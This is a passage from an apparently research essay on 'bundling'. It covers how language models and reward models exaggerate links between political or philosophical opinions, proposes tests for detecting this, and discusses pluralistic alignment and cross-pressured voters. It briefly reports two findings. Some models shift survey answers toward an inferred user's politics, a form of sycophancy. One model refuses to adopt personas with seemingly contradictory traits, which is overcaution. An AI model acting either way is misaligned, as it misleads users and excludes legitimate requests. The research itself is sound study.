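Models also exaggerate links between opinions that have little to do with party politics. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the education and specialisms of 277 professional philosophers, then asked for each philosopher's position on 100 questions. The real answers to a question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones.

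The models seemed to treat a philosopher's specialism much as the models in the other studies treated party. GPT-5.1, for example, linked working on the philosophy of biology with holding a biological view of personal identity, with a correlation of 0.93. A survey of 1,785 philosophers found no significant link between the two. Among real philosophers, the strongest correlation between any background trait and any position was 0.29 in that survey and 0.57 in the sample of 277.

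Other stereotypes exaggerated a real tendency. In the large survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the simulations, the average difference was 69 points.

The human figures from the smaller group are noisy because its members had answered only 19% of the questions. But noise tends to inflate the largest of many correlations, so it doesn't explain why the models' correlations were even higher.

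### People with unexpected opinions

A persona can also hold an opinion that is unusual for its group. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested seven models, all now several generations old, with personas such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. The models had to write statements that the persona would agree with. GPT-4 then labelled which side of the issue each statement supported, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators.

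The models were on average 9.7 percentage points less likely to write a statement that supported a persona's opinion when that opinion was unusual for the persona's political, racial or gender group. For political personas, the share of statements that did so fell from 92.5% to 75.9%. Almost a quarter of the statements for personas with politically unusual opinions supported the wrong side, even though the prompt had stated the persona's opinion.

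Many people don't follow the party line on every issue. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

No published study seems to have repeated this test on current models, so the size of the gap today is unknown, but there are signs that the problem persists. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) presents a training method meant to make personas more faithful, and reports that the model still often fails to portray a socially liberal supporter of military spending. The model gives the persona a single consistent outlook instead, possibly because part of the training penalises contradictions. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model that sometimes refuses to adopt a persona whose traits seem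 contradictory. If this happened with cross-pressured people, they would be missing from the simulated data altogether.

An unfinished draft by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compares estimates from about 30 models with real answers to 30 policy questions from a large US survey. The models relied heavily on a person's party. Every model estimated support for the policies less accurately for Republicans than for Democrats. For GPT-5 mini, the median error was 19 percentage points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats.

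Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do much worse with rare profiles, such as Black Republicans. Their figures for GPT-3.5 only partly support this. The model's average error was slightly lower for Black Republicans (27 points) than for white Republicans (29 points). But it correctly predicted which side the majority took on only 50% of the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so the figures for them are less certain than those for larger groups.

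### The right pattern at the wrong strength

Other evidence seems more favourable to the models. Ma and Powell told GPT-4o how a person had responded to one of their 64 statements, and asked it to predict the person's response to another. They repeated this for every pair of statements and every possible response, then calculated how strongly GPT-4o linked each pair. The strength of these links had a correlation of 0.80 with the strength of the links in people's actual responses. The correlation was almost as high, at 0.77, for pairs of statements that weren't similar in meaning.

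GPT-4o could also use these links to predict individuals' responses. Given a person's responses to three statements, it predicted their exact response to a fourth, dissimilar statement on a five-point scale 40% of the time. A statistical model trained on the survey was right 44% of the time, and chance would give 29%.

This is compatible with the evidence of exaggeration, because two sets of links can correlate highly even when one set is much stronger than the other. If three pairs of opinions correlate at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 among people, and at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in a model, the two sets correlate perfectly. The model reproduces the pattern of which opinions tend to go together but makes every link three times too strong. In Ma and Powell's study, the human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1.

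Some of that clustering comes from the method, however. Ma and Powell asked GPT-4o for a single best guess with almost no randomness, so each correlation is calculated from only five predictions. Suppose that as a person's agreement with one statement rises from 1 to 5, the model's best guesses for their agreement with another are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. These predictions are cautious, but their correlation with the ratings of the first statement is 0.89. Bang and colleagues' ratios are better evidence of exaggeration because they compare many simulated people with many real ones.

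Their test of how people respond to news stories gave a similar result. They gave personas stories, on subjects such as crime and terrorism, that had changed real people's support for federal spending. Qwen's personas showed roughly the same pattern of effects as people (a correlation of 0.85). But the average effect of a story on support for spending on its own subject was 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for people.

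Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found something similar outside politics. They had 37 models imitate Lithuanian employees answering questions about their work. The models got the direction of the main relationships right. But the researchers also tested seven indirect paths, such as one attitude influencing performance through another. On four of them, the models produced statistically significant effects where the real employees showed none.

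A model doesn't always get even the pattern of correlations between opinions right. In Shi and Haupt's study, the correlations between philosophical positions in the simulations barely resembled those among real philosophers. The match was between 0.04 and 0.16, though gaps in the human data would have lowered it.

A model that correctly identifies which opinions tend to go together can be useful for estimating how opinions correlate across a population, if a researcher corrects the strength of the correlations. But it is a poor source of preference data about individuals, because the people it mispredicts are disproportionately those whose opinions don't follow the pattern.

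### Does preference training make this worse?

Most of these studies tested only tuned models, so they can't show whether the exaggeration comes from preference training. Suchecki and Florès note that RLHF is known to make a model's answers less varied, but they don't claim that it caused their results.

Liu and colleagues' figures allow a closer comparison, because they include two sizes of a model called Tulu 2 with and without DPO.

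| Model | Typical political persona | Unusual political persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, without DPO | 90.0% | 63.8% | 26.2 points |
| Tulu 2 7B, with DPO | 93.5% | 69.5% | 24.0 points |
| Tulu 2 70B, without DPO | 86.3% | 75.6% | 10.7 points |
| Tulu 2 70B, with DPO | 90.6% | 81.5% | 9.1 points |

The versions with DPO were about six points better at representing people with unusual opinions. The gap was also slightly smaller, though the change was within the margins of error. Preference training therefore doesn't seem to have caused this weakness in Tulu 2. But the statements the DPO versions wrote for any one persona were more alike. By Liu and colleagues' measure, the variety in meaning was 17% lower for the small model and 11% lower for the large one.

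Shi and Haupt found a similar trade-off when they used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on real philosophers' positions. In each training pair, the preferred answer was a position that a philosopher held, and the rejected answer was its opposite. After training, the overall spread of strong and weak correlations was closer to the human one. But on 15 of the 100 questions, every simulated philosopher gave the same answer, so those questions had no correlations to measure and the improvement doesn't extend to them.

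Reward models can also stereotype the people they are supposed to represent. Elle described demographic groups to public reward models and checked whether this moved the models' scores closer to each group's survey answers. Most models matched the groups better without the description. Adding a user's traits to the prompt may therefore make a reward model less accurate about that user's opinions.

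## How can bundling be detected?

Bundling can occur in annotators' opinions, a reward model's scores, its guesses about individual people, or a tuned model's own positions. Each needs a different test, because a model can show one kind of bundling without another.

| What the test examines | What it needs | What it computes | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset | Each annotator's party and judgements on several issues | Correlations between issues, overall and within each party | Opinions copied from a party and opinions that led people to choose the party |
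| Pooled reward model | Answers with all four combinations of two positions | Whether the score for one position depends on the other | Links learned from annotators and links inherited from the base model |
| Personalised reward model | New people whose positions on several issues are known | Errors on cross-pressured people and on people who follow a party line | Exaggerated and accurate links, unless there is a baseline |
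| Tuned model | Training data for each side of one issue | How far positions on other issues move | Links that training created and links it strengthened |

### Correlations in a preference dataset

The researcher starts with a table that has one row per annotator and one column per issue. Each cell records which side the annotator favoured, coded so that higher numbers always mean the same party's side.

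The next step is to correlate the columns. Ordinary correlations treat the steps of a five-point scale as equally far apart, and they come out closer to zero when the scale has only a few steps. *From traces to measures* (2024) therefore uses polychoric correlations for five-point ratings, as Barrie and Cerina did for their survey questions. A polychoric correlation treats each answer as a rounded version of a continuous opinion with a bell-shaped distribution, and estimates the correlation between those opinions.

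Ordinary and polychoric correlations can differ a lot. In the earlier crowd of 100 annotators, 45 supported both policies, 15 only A, 15 only B and 25 neither. The ordinary correlation is 0.375, but the polychoric one is about 0.56. Comparing a polychoric figure for annotators with an ordinary one for the public would make the annotators look more partisan than they are.

Two numbers can then summarise the correlations. One is the share of variance on the first principal component, the single scale that captures the most variation in people's answers. With two issues and a correlation of *r*, this share is (1 + r) / 2. It is 69% in the crowd above and would be 50% if the issues were independent.

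The other is effective dependence, which Peña and Rodríguez (2003), in *Descriptive measures of multivariate scatter and linear dependence*, introduced. For *p* issues with correlation matrix *R*, it is

$$\text{effective dependence} = 1 - |R|^{1/p}$$

The determinant |R| is 1 if all the issues are uncorrelated, and 0 if the answers on one issue can be calculated exactly from the others. With two issues, |R| is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.375, |R| is 0.86 and the effective dependence is 1 − √0.86, or 0.07.

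| Pattern of opinions | First component | Effective dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Two issues, correlation 0.375 | 69% | 0.07 |
| Ten issues, all correlations 0.375 | 44% | 0.24 |
| Four issues, all correlations 0.2 | 40% | 0.05 |
| Four issues in two separate pairs, correlation 0.6 within each pair | 40% | 0.20 |

The first two rows have the same correlation but very different summaries, so it is safest to compare groups on the same set of issues. It also helps to calculate both numbers, because in the last two rows, one loose package and two tight but unconnected pairs have the same share of variance on the first component, but their effective dependence differs.

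Some correlation will appear by chance. A researcher can estimate how much by repeatedly shuffling each column separately, which breaks any link between issues, and recalculating the summaries. Missing answers are a bigger problem. In PARETO, the dataset from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, each participant gave positions on only four of 20 issues, so about 235 people answered any given pair, and each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.13. When correlations for different pairs come from different people, they can also be mutually inconsistent, which can make the determinant negative and effective dependence meaningless.

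Counting people with mixed views can miss bundling. If four unrelated issues each divided the public in half, 87.5% of people would have mixed views, so the fact that most people in PARETO had mixed views is compatible with a good deal of bundling.

The last step is to repeat the calculation within each party. Suppose the crowd of 100 consists of 50 people from a party in which 90% support each policy, and 50 from a party in which 30% do. If views on A and B are independent within each party, exactly 45 people support both policies, 15 support only A, 15 support only B and 25 support neither. The correlation is 0.375 overall and zero within each party, so the difference between the parties accounts for all of it. This doesn't show that people copied their party, because they may have chosen a party that matched their opinions.

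Answer style can create correlations too. In *From traces to measures*, a language model's ratings of texts grouped partly by whether the questions were worded positively or negatively, although the two groups of questions did not differ meaningfully in content. People who tend to agree with everything cause the same problem. The remedy is to word half of the issues so that agreement is the left-wing answer, and half so that it is the right-wing one.

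### Four answers for a pooled reward model

A pooled reward model has no annotators to correlate, but it can score any text. A researcher can therefore write four answers to a prompt that covers two unrelated issues. Let A+ and B+ be one party's positions on the two issues, and A− and B− the other party's. The test is

$$\text{interaction} = r(A^+B^+) + r(A^-B^-) - r(A^+B^-) - r(A^-B^+)$$

where *r* is the reward. A value above zero means that combinations matching a party line earn more than the sum of their parts.

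Suppose the scores are 2.0 for A+B+, 0.3 for A−B−, 0.6 for A+B− and 0.5 for A−B+. The interaction is 2.0 + 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.2. Switching from A− to A+ adds 1.5 to an answer that contains B+, but only 0.3 to one that contains B−. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that 82% of people would prefer A+ to A− when both answers contain B+, and 57% when both contain B−.

A lean alone doesn't produce an interaction. If A+ and B+ each add one point regardless of the other position, the scores are 2, 0, 1 and 1, and the interaction is zero.

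The test follows from the definition of bundling. No published study seems to have applied it to party positions, but the arithmetic is used elsewhere. In conjoint surveys, people choose between candidates or products with randomly assigned features. *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data* (2025) describes a standard measure of whether two of these features are worth more together than separately. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar calculation to check whether features contribute independently to fitted reward functions.

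In *PRISM*, a paper unrelated to the dataset of that name, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) used the same four combinations on an AI judge of news summaries. They told the judge to give more or less weight to each of two properties, such as length and formality. Across 15 pairs of properties, the typical interaction was 30% to 34% as large as the typical effect of a single property. In the made-up political example, this ratio would be 70%. Since interactions of this size appeared without any politics, an interaction above zero isn't enough to show partisan bundling. The interaction for party positions should also be larger than for arbitrary pairs of positions that no party combines.

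The interaction also depends on the scale of the scores. Converting scores of 2, 0, 1 and 1 to a 0-to-1 scale with the usual logistic formula would change the interaction from zero to −0.08. A reversal occurs when A+ raises the score of an answer that contains B+ but lowers the score of one that contains B−. It is stronger evidence because no change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order can remove it. Annotators who want an answer to match their views completely would produce such a reversal in the correlated crowd.

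An interaction of zero doesn't rule out every kind of bundling. In the earlier model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, the interaction is always zero, but training on A still shifts the score for B through the feature they share. Only a training experiment can detect this shift, because the four-answer test measures only a preference for certain combinations of opinions.

### Keeping wording out of the result

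The simplest way to build the four answers is to write one passage for each of the four positions and combine them in pairs. Each passage appears once in an answer whose score the formula adds and once in an answer whose score it subtracts, so the effect of a friendlier tone in the A+ passage, for example, cancels out. The two passages in each answer should be separate paragraphs, because a writer joining them would naturally use "and" for matching positions and "but" for mixed ones, and the reward model may respond to that difference. Each pair should also appear in both orders.

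The effect of clashing vocabulary doesn't cancel out. Two passages in one party's typical language may score well together because their styles match, and wording can outweigh position, as Blair and colleagues found with text embeddings. A researcher can separate the two by writing every passage in each party's vocabulary, which makes 16 answers instead of four, and averaging the interaction over the wordings.

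If a language model writes the passages, it will change more than the position. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when asked to change only an attribute such as sentiment. They therefore have the model rewrite its own rewrite to restore the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites, so that both contain its habitual corrections. This method assumes that the effects of those corrections add to the reward, which is awkward for the four-answer test because that test is meant to check whether the reward is additive.

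### Where did the interaction come from?

A positive interaction may come from the base model rather than the annotators. To test this, a researcher can train reward models from two base models on the same preferences, as Christian and colleagues did in their study of inherited values. If the interactions differ, at least part of the difference comes from the base models.

A second approach also works for models that developers tune with DPO. Christian and colleagues point out that the difference between any two language models can serve as a reward. For a starting model and its tuned version, that reward is

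$$r(\text{answer}) = \beta \log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{answer})}{P_{\text{start}}(\text{answer})}$$

plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels in the four-answer test. (Here β is a scaling factor.) Using this reward shows how much of the interaction tuning added, because it subtracts whatever was already in the starting model. It can be unreliable when both models consider an answer extremely unlikely, since a trivial change in probability then produces a large change in the logarithm.

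### Holding out cross-pressured people

To test whether a personalised reward model serves people with unusual combinations of views as well as it could, a researcher excludes a group of people from training and records their positions on several issues. The model then receives a few of each person's choices on some issues and predicts their choices on others. The researcher compares its errors on cross-pressured people with its errors on people who follow a party line.

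Some difference is unavoidable. The table gives the average squared error of three ways to predict views on B from views on A in the correlated crowd.

| Prediction about B | Party-line people | Cross-pressured people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% support for everyone | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Accurate: 75% for supporters of A, 37.5% for opponents | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Everyone follows the party line | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

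Even accurate probabilities produce an error gap of 0.39 between the two groups. A larger gap suggests that the model exaggerates the link between A and B. The average error can also reveal the exaggeration, but only if the researcher scores probabilities. Counting right and wrong guesses would miss it if opponents of A were predicted to oppose B, because the accurate and party-line predictions would then both be right for 70 people.

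The researcher should then give the model more choices from each person, including some about B. Errors on cross-pressured people should fall as the model receives direct evidence of their views. If the errors stop falling while they are still high, the model probably has too few dimensions to represent these people.

Careless answers can distort this test. If each recorded position has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 18% of the 70 party-line people, about 13, would appear cross-pressured. They would make up about a third of everyone who appears cross-pressured. Asking about each issue twice, and keeping only people who give the same answer both times, removes most of these mistakes.

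### Training on one issue and measuring others

For a tuned model, the researcher trains one copy towards A+ and another towards A−, then asks both about B. The share of the change that carries over is

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{B position of A}^+\text{ copy} - \text{B position of A}^-\text{ copy}}{\text{A position of A}^+\text{ copy} - \text{A position of A}^-\text{ copy}}$$

For Graham and colleagues' economics experiment, this gives about 0.72 on subjects outside economics. Subtracting one copy's results from the other's removes any change the two share, such as the greater willingness to express opinions in Terry's sports experiment. To test preference training rather than imitation, the researcher would train both copies on the same pairs of answers but, for one copy, reverse which answer in each pair counts as better.

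The two sets of training answers should differ only in the position they take. Graham and colleagues had a model write all the versions of each answer in a single request, then removed material about other topics. They also used one company's model to write the answers and trained another company's model on them, because a model's output can carry hidden traces that influence models of the same family. Several training runs for each side would show how much of the transfer is due to chance.

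Neutral answers should be measured separately from answers that take a side. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) first estimates how likely a model is to avoid a question, then estimates its lean from the answers that take a side. Without this separation, a copy that stops avoiding questions about abortion could look like one that has changed its position. The paper also warns against treating a middle option such as "maybe" as a refusal, since the two can mean different things.

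Who appears to be asking can affect a model's answers even more. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026), six models answered the same survey questions for people with different stated identities. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect. A researcher should therefore keep the stated identity the same for both copies and repeat the test with several identities.

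The same design can be adapted into a test that requires no training. One user could say only that they support stricter gun laws, without stating a party, and then ask about abortion. Another user could say that they oppose stricter gun laws and ask the same question. If the answers differ consistently, the model is using the user's view on guns to predict what they want to hear about abortion.

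### Which baseline is right?

Researchers could compare a measured link between two issues with zero, with the correlation between people's opinions on those issues, or with the link that is logically justified. The right baseline depends on what the model is doing.

Links between a model's own positions should be judged by logic, because a correlation among people gives the model no reason to change one position after changing another. If the issues are unrelated, the baseline is therefore zero plus any effect found between arbitrary pairs of positions.

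The baseline for a model's predictions about people is the correlation between opinions in the population the model serves, measured with the same questions and a similar amount of noise in the answers. If that correlation is 0.375, predictions that imply 0.6 overstate it, and predictions that imply zero leave out useful information.

Researchers should compare correlations pair by pair as well as on average, because a model can match the human average without grouping opinions the way people do. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer, as simulated survey respondents. Most had correlations close to the human level, but nearly all their answers moved in one general direction instead of forming the separate groups seen in people.

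A personalised reward model can also be compared with a simple statistical model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored simulated employees on how closely they reproduced the statistical patterns in real answers. The best language model scored 0.81, a statistical model fitted to other employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89. If a personalised reward model predicts cross-pressured people less accurately than such a simple model, it is failing to use available information.

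### Are the issues really unrelated?

All these tests depend on choosing unrelated issues, and a researcher's own politics may influence that choice. One safeguard is to ask people from both parties to ignore who holds each opinion and judge whether one, if correct, would give any reason to accept or reject the other. The researcher then keeps only the pairs that both sides call unrelated.

Testing many pairs of opinions also helps, with some pairs logically related but weakly tied to party and others logically unrelated but strongly tied to party. If a model's associations between opinions follow party correlations even among the unrelated pairs, a hidden logical connection is less likely to explain them.

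Researchers can also check for bundling using countries where parties combine positions differently. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) records that Sweden's Left Party, Greens and Centre Party fully support introducing a third legal gender. The Social Democrats, the largest party on the left, fully oppose it, as do the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) found that each of the two major parties in South Korea's legislature was internally divided on social issues.

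A logical link between two positions should hold in every country. If a model has instead learned local packages of opinions, its predictions about people should change with the country. The correlations between social and economic views in *What Societies Are Polarized About* would make a good test, because they are strong in the United States, weak in Sweden and slightly negative in Hungary. A model that had learned only the American package would predict a strong correlation in all three. The questions need careful translation, though, because a policy such as public health insurance can be a radical proposal in one country and the status quo in another.

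## What is lost when a model learns party packages?

A model that has learned party packages will make its worst mistakes about cross-pressured people. How much they lose depends on what the model is supposed to do when people disagree. Bundling can interfere with each of the three aims described in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). A model could show the range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism), adapt to a given person or perspective (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a population would (distributional pluralism).

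### Three ways to serve people who disagree

Overton pluralism means that a model should present all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

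Little is lost when a question covers a single issue. A model that associates stricter gun laws with other party positions can still list the arguments for and against those laws. But if someone asks what the next government should do, the model might describe a typical Democratic programme and a typical Republican one. That answer leaves out everyone who wants some policies from each, even though it looks balanced.

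Requiring a minimum level of support sounds reasonable but can have the same effect. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers and keeping those with enough support. In the earlier crowd of 100 people, a 20% threshold would keep "both policies" and "neither" but drop the two mixed answers, although 30 people hold one or the other. Each extra issue spreads people with mixed views over more combinations, so each combination is less likely to reach the threshold. Applying the threshold to each issue separately would keep both sides of both issues.

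Some systems could build party packages into their design. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives. It contrasts this with an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, which combines a general model with models of particular communities and summarises the result. If those communities were political parties, the summary would probably consist of party programmes.

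Steerable pluralism requires an answer to be consistent with, or follow from, the attribute the user specifies. No position on abortion follows from support for stricter gun laws, so learning that a user supports them shouldn't change what the model writes about abortion on that user's behalf, but it does change what a model that has learned party packages writes. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can flatten people into stereotypes, and suggest testing attributes in combination. But specifying an attribute narrower than "conservative" doesn't prevent stereotyping if the model treats it as a sign of a broad one, as models seemed to do with liberals who supported higher military spending.

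Bundling is easiest to miss under distributional pluralism, because the definition applies to one prompt at a time. It requires the model to give each answer to a prompt as often as the population does. The table compares the same crowd with a model that has learned only the two packages.

| | Both policies | Only A | Only B | Neither | Support for A | Support for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
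| Real people | 45% | 15% | 15% | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| Bundled model | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

If a researcher asks about A and B separately, the model's answers match the population perfectly. The model fails only when one prompt covers both issues, or when the researcher checks which answers come from the same simulated person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionsQA as one of two widely used benchmarks for this kind of pluralism. Because OpinionsQA consists of separate survey questions, a model could do well on it while misrepresenting how opinions combine. A campaign that used such a model to estimate how many voters want A without B would get zero instead of 15%.

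*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) criticises all three kinds of pluralism for including too little about how society organises people's values. Party packages are a good example of what they leave out. But adding social structure could backfire if developers represented society mainly by its parties.

### How many people are cross-pressured?

The pollster Echelon Insights asks voters nine cultural and nine economic questions and averages each set into a score. In its *2025 Political Tribes Briefing*, 22% of 982 likely voters were culturally conservative and economically liberal, and 5% were the reverse. Together these groups made up 27% of voters, up from 20% in 2021. If the two scores were unrelated, about 51% of voters would have been conservative on one and liberal on the other, so Americans' cultural and economic views are strongly but far from completely bundled.

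These averages hide many disagreements. Someone who takes the liberal side on eight cultural questions but opposes gun control still counts as culturally liberal. A few voters also count as split when their views barely conflict, such as one who scores 49 on one scale and 51 on the other. Counting disagreements on single issues gives a higher figure, such as the 44.5% that Liu and colleagues found among self-described liberals and conservatives.

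Political scientists disagree about what mixed answers mean. People who give them may hold centrist views on each issue, or strong views that point in different directions. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, tried to tell these people apart using the answers of 285,485 survey respondents. Their statistical model assigns each person a probability of being one of three types, and each type has its own formula for the chance that person *i* says yes to question *j*:

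$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Left–right:}\quad & \Lambda(\beta_j(x_i-\alpha_j))\\
\text{Idiosyncratic:}\quad & \lambda_j\\
\text{Inattentive:}\quad & 0.5
\end{aligned}
$$

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The person's position on the left–right scale is x, the point where the question divides left from right is α, and β measures how sharply it divides them. For idiosyncratic people, each question has its own rate of yes answers, λ.

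By this method, 72.8% of respondents fitted the left–right scale, 20.7% were idiosyncratic and 6.5% were inattentive. Fowler and colleagues concluded that many people with mixed answers are real centrists. A centrist might oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15, which is one liberal answer and one conservative one. In a 2010 survey that asked both questions, people the model placed in the middle of the scale were the most likely to answer this way.

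Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, point out that the rate λ in the second formula depends on the question but not on the person, so all idiosyncratic people must have the same pattern of views. If the category fits libertarians, it can't also fit people who are left-wing on economics and conservative on social issues. The model then tends to place the second group near the middle of the left–right scale and count them as centrists. When Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 people whose views in 15 policy areas were unrelated, the model put about three-quarters of them on the left–right scale.

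This is a convincing objection to the 72.8% figure, but it doesn't show how many people hold strong views on both sides. Broockman and Lauderdale also cite more direct evidence. On a typical issue, only 18% of voters support a policy more moderate than both parties' positions, and voters with mixed views are no more likely to do so than consistent liberals or conservatives. Even Fowler and colleagues estimate that just under half of the people closest to the middle of the scale are idiosyncratic.

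The label "moderate" doesn't show whether someone holds strong mixed views either. *Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation* (Morris, 2026) describes a survey in which Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans what their ideal party would stand for. A language model sorted the replies, and only 8% of self-described moderates had described a moderate party. Many of the others wanted left-wing or right-wing policies, lower prices or a challenge to the political system. But a wish for lower prices reveals little about someone's views on guns or abortion, so the survey is weak evidence that moderates hold strong mixed views.

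A party package misrepresents both centrists and people with idiosyncratic views. Fowler and colleagues found that both groups leaned towards the Republican side on late-term abortion and the Democratic side on assault weapons. Among centrists, 63% wanted to ban late-term abortions and 70% wanted to ban assault weapons. Among the idiosyncratic group, the figures were 85% and 73%.

The dispute matters more for personalisation. A one-dimensional model gives cautious answers to someone in the middle of its scale. These may suit a centrist, but a person who firmly supports gun control and firmly opposes abortion will find them too weak.

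About a quarter of American voters probably side with one party on economics overall and the other on culture, and probably closer to half disagree with their own side on at least one prominent issue.

### The Ostrogorski paradox

Packages can misrepresent a majority as well as a minority, as the Ostrogorski paradox shows. The paradox can arise with only five voters and three issues when each voter supports the party they agree with on most issues.

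| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

Party X wins the election, although a majority prefers party Y's position on every issue.

Suppose the same voters, with the same opinions, annotate two datasets. In the first, they compare answers about one issue at a time. Y's position wins 60% of the choices on each issue, so a pooled reward model learns a score gap of 0.41 in Y's favour. In the second, they compare answers that each set out a complete party programme. X's programme wins 60% of the choices, so the model learns a gap of 0.41 in X's favour. If the model divides this gap evenly among the three positions, it will favour the less popular side of every issue.

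X's advantage came from offering only two packages, and adding mixed answers reverses it. There are eight possible combinations of positions on the three issues. If annotators choose whichever answer matches more of their views, and pick at random when tied, Y's full programme wins an average of 57% of comparisons against the seven other answers, and X's wins 43%.

Three of the five voters prefer X's programme to Y's, so the election result isn't simply a mistake. But X's programme matches only 6 of the group's 15 opinions, while Y's matches 9. Which programme serves the group better depends on whether satisfying more people matters more than satisfying more opinions, and on how much each voter cares about each issue. Neither dataset records how much voters care.

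The American public also sides with different parties on different issues. *A Year Ahead of the Midterms, Americans' Dim Views of Both Parties* (Shepard, Cerda and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% agreed with the Republicans on crime and 28% with the Democrats. The Republicans also led on immigration, by 44% to 35%, while the Democrats led on health care, the environment, abortion and race. A model that had learned either party's package would take the less popular side on several of these issues.

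Learning each issue separately avoids this, but the resulting model may not resemble a typical person. In Echelon Insights' survey, the conservative side was ahead on five of the nine cultural questions and the liberal side on eight of the nine economic ones. A model that gave the more popular answer to each question would answer in favor of fully funded police, more border enforcement and higher taxes on the rich. Only 22% of voters combine cultural conservatism with economic liberalism.

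### Could models spread bundling to users?

A bundled model might also make its users' opinions more partisan. A survey experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether talking to a model changes political opinions at all. In it, 1,523 Americans considered a proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation. Some models had hidden instructions to argue for one side, some had instructions to present both sides, and others were told only to stay on the topic. Participants then said whether they supported the proposal.

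On average, talking to a model that leaned to one side moved people 3.5 percentage points towards its position. This effect came from models instructed to argue a side, which moved people 10.6 points more than models that answered naturally. For the models that answered naturally, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect than one short one, but the experiment didn't test this.

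The study measured opinions on each topic separately, so the result doesn't show whether people's views became more consistent across issues. But participants discussed the topics in random order, and the side the model took on one topic didn't depend on the side it took on another. A researcher could therefore help answer that question by checking whether hearing an argument for gun control changed people's later answers about taxes.

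Persuasion alone creates bundling mainly when different people hear different packages. Suppose opinions on two policies are evenly split and unrelated, and persuasion works independently on each. If everyone uses an assistant that raises support for both policies by 10 points, support for each rises to 60%, but the correlation stays at zero. If instead half of the population uses that assistant and the other half uses one that lowers support for both by 10 points, the correlation becomes (0.1 / 0.5)², or 0.04. That is a third of the 0.12 that Baldassarri and Gelman found between issues from different domains, but producing it would require openly partisan assistants with lasting effects.

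People's own resistance could add to this. When a model argued against a participant's party, it was about 6 points less persuasive. If people accept arguments for their own party's positions more readily, even an assistant that argued equally often for each side would move them closer to the party line. This finding needs replication because Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted no difference, their pilot study had pointed the other way, and the difference was statistically reliable only when they combined the models that argued a side with those that didn't.

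### When are packages useful?

The best case for packages comes from elections, because each voter must choose between whole programmes and a government needs a majority that will pass laws on many subjects. Cato Unbound's *How Moderates Describe Themselves* (2019) summarises an argument by Jason Sorens that parties with sharp ideological differences give voters a meaningful choice, and that party discipline should be stronger. But in Shepard and colleagues' survey, although 60% of Americans saw a great deal of difference between what the parties stand for, about a quarter said neither party represented people like them well.

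This defence applies when someone asks a chatbot to compare the parties or predict what a government will do, but not when someone asks about gun laws and then about abortion, because those two answers don't have to form a programme that a parliament could pass.

Some positions need to be judged together, even outside elections. A person might support a carbon tax only if the government uses the money to cut income tax. Flanigan and Si study such priorities, which they call inseparable. For example, someone who wants a rule to spread harm fairly between groups can't judge one decision without knowing the others. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can completely miss the strongest of these priorities. A model that learned every issue separately would therefore lose some connections that people have good reasons to make. But these connections are part of one person's reasoning,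 and a correlation across a population doesn't reveal them.

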